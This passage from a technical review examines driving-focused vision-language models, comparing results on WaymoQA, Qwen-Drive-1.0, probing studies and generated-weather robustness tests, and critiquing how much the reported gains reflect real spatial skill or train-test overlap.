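*WaymoQA* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains about 35,000 questions, written by hand, about Waymo recordings, focusing on the moments before a possible collision. Each scene has eight camera views. Some questions come in two stages. The first might ask how to avoid a parked motorcycle, and the second how to deal with the oncoming car that the manoeuvre puts in the way.

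To find out whether the content of the training questions mattered, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three different sets with the same settings and training budget, and tested each version on WaymoQA:

| Training data | All questions | Safety-critical questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WaymoQA, complete | 67.8% | 65.8% |
| WaymoQA, ordinary scenes only | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| NuScenes-QA, same number of questions | 55.9% | 52.9% |

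Training on all of WaymoQA beat training on the nuScenes questions by 11.9 points overall and 12.9 points on safety-critical questions. Yu and colleagues correctly conclude that extra driving questions alone cannot explain the improvement, but the comparison favors WaymoQA because its training and test questions share cameras and a question bank. In a fairer comparison within WaymoQA, adding the safety-critical examples to training raised scores by 4.6 points overall and 5.6 points on safety-critical questions.

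More than half of the 11.9-point gap may come from NuScenes-QA training making the model worse. In the study's main results, the untrained model scored 62.4% on image questions and 63.8% on video questions. If those scores apply here too, training on NuScenes-QA lowered the score by 6 to 8 points, and training on the ordinary WaymoQA scenes would have made almost no difference. This is somewhat uncertain, because the main results also give the fully trained model about 73% instead of 67.8%, so the two experiments evidently differed in some way. A plausible explanation for the drop is that NuScenes-QA mostly rewards short answers about whether objects are present and how many there are, which is poor preparation for choosing between full sentences about risk.

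#### Did the model learn to use the pictures?

Yu and colleagues also tested the model without images, a baseline that many driving studies lack. Training raised its score only from 39.7% to 40.5% without images, compared with 62.4% to 72.9% on the image questions with them, so the gain depends almost entirely on the images. The model could not have memorised the wrong answers, because it trained on open-ended questions and never saw the multiple-choice options during training.

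But only 494 of WaymoQA's questions, or 1.4%, are purely about spatial relations. On the video version of these, training raised the score from 52.3% to 61.9%. Judging from the published percentages, the test probably had about 42 questions, so the gain would be only four answers. LLaVA-OneVision-7B also scored 61.9% without any WaymoQA training, and people scored 90.5%.

The side and rear cameras also helped less than one would expect from the design. On the image questions, the trained model scored 70.8% with the front view alone and 72.9% with all eight views, so most questions evidently do not depend on what is beside or behind the car.

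#### Other question sets and simulated routes

The tests of transfer from WaymoQA use images from sources other than the fine-tuning data, unlike the SURDS test of OmniDrive-R1. Accuracy rose from 47.1% to 58.8% on DriveLM's nuScenes questions and from 41.8% to 54.8% on NuPlanQA. This is decent evidence that the training teaches something more general than Waymo's cameras and streets. It is weaker evidence of better vision, because neither test was also run without the images. "Going ahead" is by far the most common answer to some of DriveLM's questions, so a model can improve its accuracy there by favouring answers that describe normal driving.

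Yu and colleagues also let a driving model control a car in the Bench2Drive simulator. Adding WaymoQA to its path training raised the driving score from 65.0 to 71.2 on 12 random routes and from 57.4 to 63.4 on 16 safety-critical ones. The number of routes completed successfully rose only from one to two in each set. Yu and colleagues treat these results as supporting evidence only, which seems right.

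### Learning to drive without forgetting the rest

Driving training can damage a model's other abilities, such as recognizing a mattress, that matter when something unusual appears on the road. The loss can appear severe. In *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (Qwen Team, 2026), NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5-10B, which descends from the Cosmos-Reason2 models, scored 9.1% on the driving test VLADBench, while Cosmos-Reason2-8B scored 56.4%. The team warns that Alpamayo's low score on a separate test of causal reasoning may reflect trouble following instructions or an unfamiliar input format, which could also explain its VLADBench score.

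The team's own model starts from Qwen3.5-4B. To limit forgetting, the team mixes general examples into the driving data, and 26% of the 1.54 million examples in the main training stage are not specific to driving. The team trains a separate module to plan the car's path while keeping the VLM fixed. On ten general tests of knowledge, reasoning and recognition, the driving model's average stayed within one point of the original's 67.4%. On a second group of general tests, of spatial understanding and locating objects, it scored slightly higher than the original.

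The driving results depend heavily on whether the model had trained on the benchmark's own training questions:

| Test | Benchmark's training questions used? | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen-Drive-1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SURDS | Yes | 53.0% | 66.1% |
| LingoQA | Yes | 70.4% | 77.8% |
| WaymoQA, images | Yes | 67.1% | 74.5% |
| VLADBench | No | 65.4% | 66.5% |
| Ego3D-Bench, multiple choice | No | 62.8% | 61.0% |
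| Ego3D-Bench, distance error | No | 13.2 m | 7.8 m |

The model gained 7 to 13 points on the first three tests but only about 1 point on VLADBench, and its multiple-choice score on Ego3D-Bench fell slightly. It had also trained on pictures from nuScenes, Waymo and several other driving datasets, so a benchmark that is new to the model may still show streets it saw in training.

The 41% drop in distance error is the most promising result here for spatial skill. The team attributes it to cues of known size, such as the spacing of parked cars and lane markings. But the measure is root-mean-square error, which squares each error before averaging and so gives the largest errors the most weight. If 99 answers are perfect and one is 130 metres off, the result is 13 metres. Part of the improvement could therefore come from fewer very large errors rather than more accurate typical answers. Tolerance-based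 accuracy on the same questions would show whether typical answers also improved.

On SURDS, Qwen3.5-4B scored 53.0% before the driving training, and Google's Gemma4-12B scored 52.3%. The best earlier result for a model without SURDS training was much lower, at 35.7%, from Gemini 2.0 Flash in May 2025. Unless the scoring differed or the newer models' training data included the benchmark, small general models have improved considerably at these tasks.

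### Where do the failures arise?

When a VLM puts a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road, the vision encoder may have lost the pedestrian's position, or the model may have encoded it but not used it in the answer. Researchers test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. If, for example, a probe identifies the correct side 95% of the time but the model answers correctly only 55% of the time, the information was available and the model failed to use it reliably.

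In a probing study from March 2026, classifiers (probes) trained on a model's activations from simulated scenes also worked on real nuScenes images. A probe trained on simulation can learn a quirk of computer graphics instead of the property it is meant to detect, but one that still works on photographs has probably found something the model represents similarly in both. Where the activations already contain objects' positions, training the language side of the model, or reading the positions directly from the activations, could help without a better camera or encoder.

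The real-image result is limited to close pedestrians, however, and may not hold at greater distances. With a focal length of 1,200 pixels, an adult 10 metres away is 210 pixels tall and spans about 13 of the encoder's 16-pixel squares. At 50 metres, the same person is 42 pixels tall and spans fewer than three. Once the model merges neighbouring squares, little may remain for a probe to find. Fog would presumably shorten the range further. A probe also shows only that information can be extracted, not that the model would use it if prompted differently.

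*Qwen-Drive-1.0* includes a more demanding version of this experiment, which suggests that missing information is a large part of the problem for precise positions. The team attached a large detector to the model and trained it to draw three-dimensional boxes from the model's activations. With the model frozen, the detector's mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms, was 33.5 on nuScenes. It rose to 44.0 when the model was trained too. The frozen activations contained a good deal of three-dimensional information, but the detector could not extract enough from them to match the second result.

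The detector's skill also depended on the dataset it was trained on. After training on nuScenes alone, its detection score was 34.1 on nuScenes and 16.5 on OpenScene, which uses eight cameras instead of six. Training on both raised the OpenScene score to 41.9. Some of the original drop comes from differences in how the two datasets label objects. By contrast, distance scores stayed steady across countries in *ScenePilot-4K*, where the same software labelled all the data.

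### Which remedies faced new conditions?

Many of the largest gains from training come from tests that resemble the training data. To judge a remedy for out-of-distribution failures, we need to know what was new in the test:

| Remedy | What was new in the test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on Chinese roads | Countries, and probably cameras | Spatial scores steady, action choice near chance |
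| Training on indoor scenes | Streets instead of rooms | Relations better, camera distance much worse |
| OmniDrive-R1's zooming | Questions, but not the image source | Much better at finding and comparing objects, depth still at chance |
| WaymoQA training | Other datasets | 12 to 13 points better |
| WaymoQA training | Generated weather | Larger losses than before training |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0's mixed training | Two question sets | Multiple choice about level, smaller distance errors |
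| ObsDrive's bad-weather training | Little, since it had trained on the same kinds of weather | Large gains |
| nuReasoning fine-tuning | New clips with the same question types | Large gains |
| Image restoration before detection | Little, since the restorer knew the corruption | Large gain in artificial snow, little elsewhere |

WaymoQA's weather test comes closest to measuring robustness. Yu and colleagues posed 1,000 test questions on generated versions of the same scenes at dusk, at night, under cloud, and in fog, rain and snow. The training data came mostly from bright, dry days, and 90.4% of all questions are about scenes with a dry road.

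| Average loss over six changed conditions | Ordinary scenes | Safety-critical scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.0 points | 3.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on WaymoQA | 5.9 points | 6.4 points |

On safety-critical questions, training nearly doubled the average drop in score under changed conditions. In fog, the trained model lost 7.8 points and the original lost none. The trained model was probably still more accurate overall, despite its larger drop. Training had raised its score on safety-critical image questions by about 10 points, and if the smaller sample is typical, it kept about 7 of those points in the changed conditions.

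Some objects may have moved when the weather was generated, as can happen with other generated weather. Very few of the 1,000 questions can have been about spatial relations, so the losses are mostly in judgments about risk and what the driver should do.
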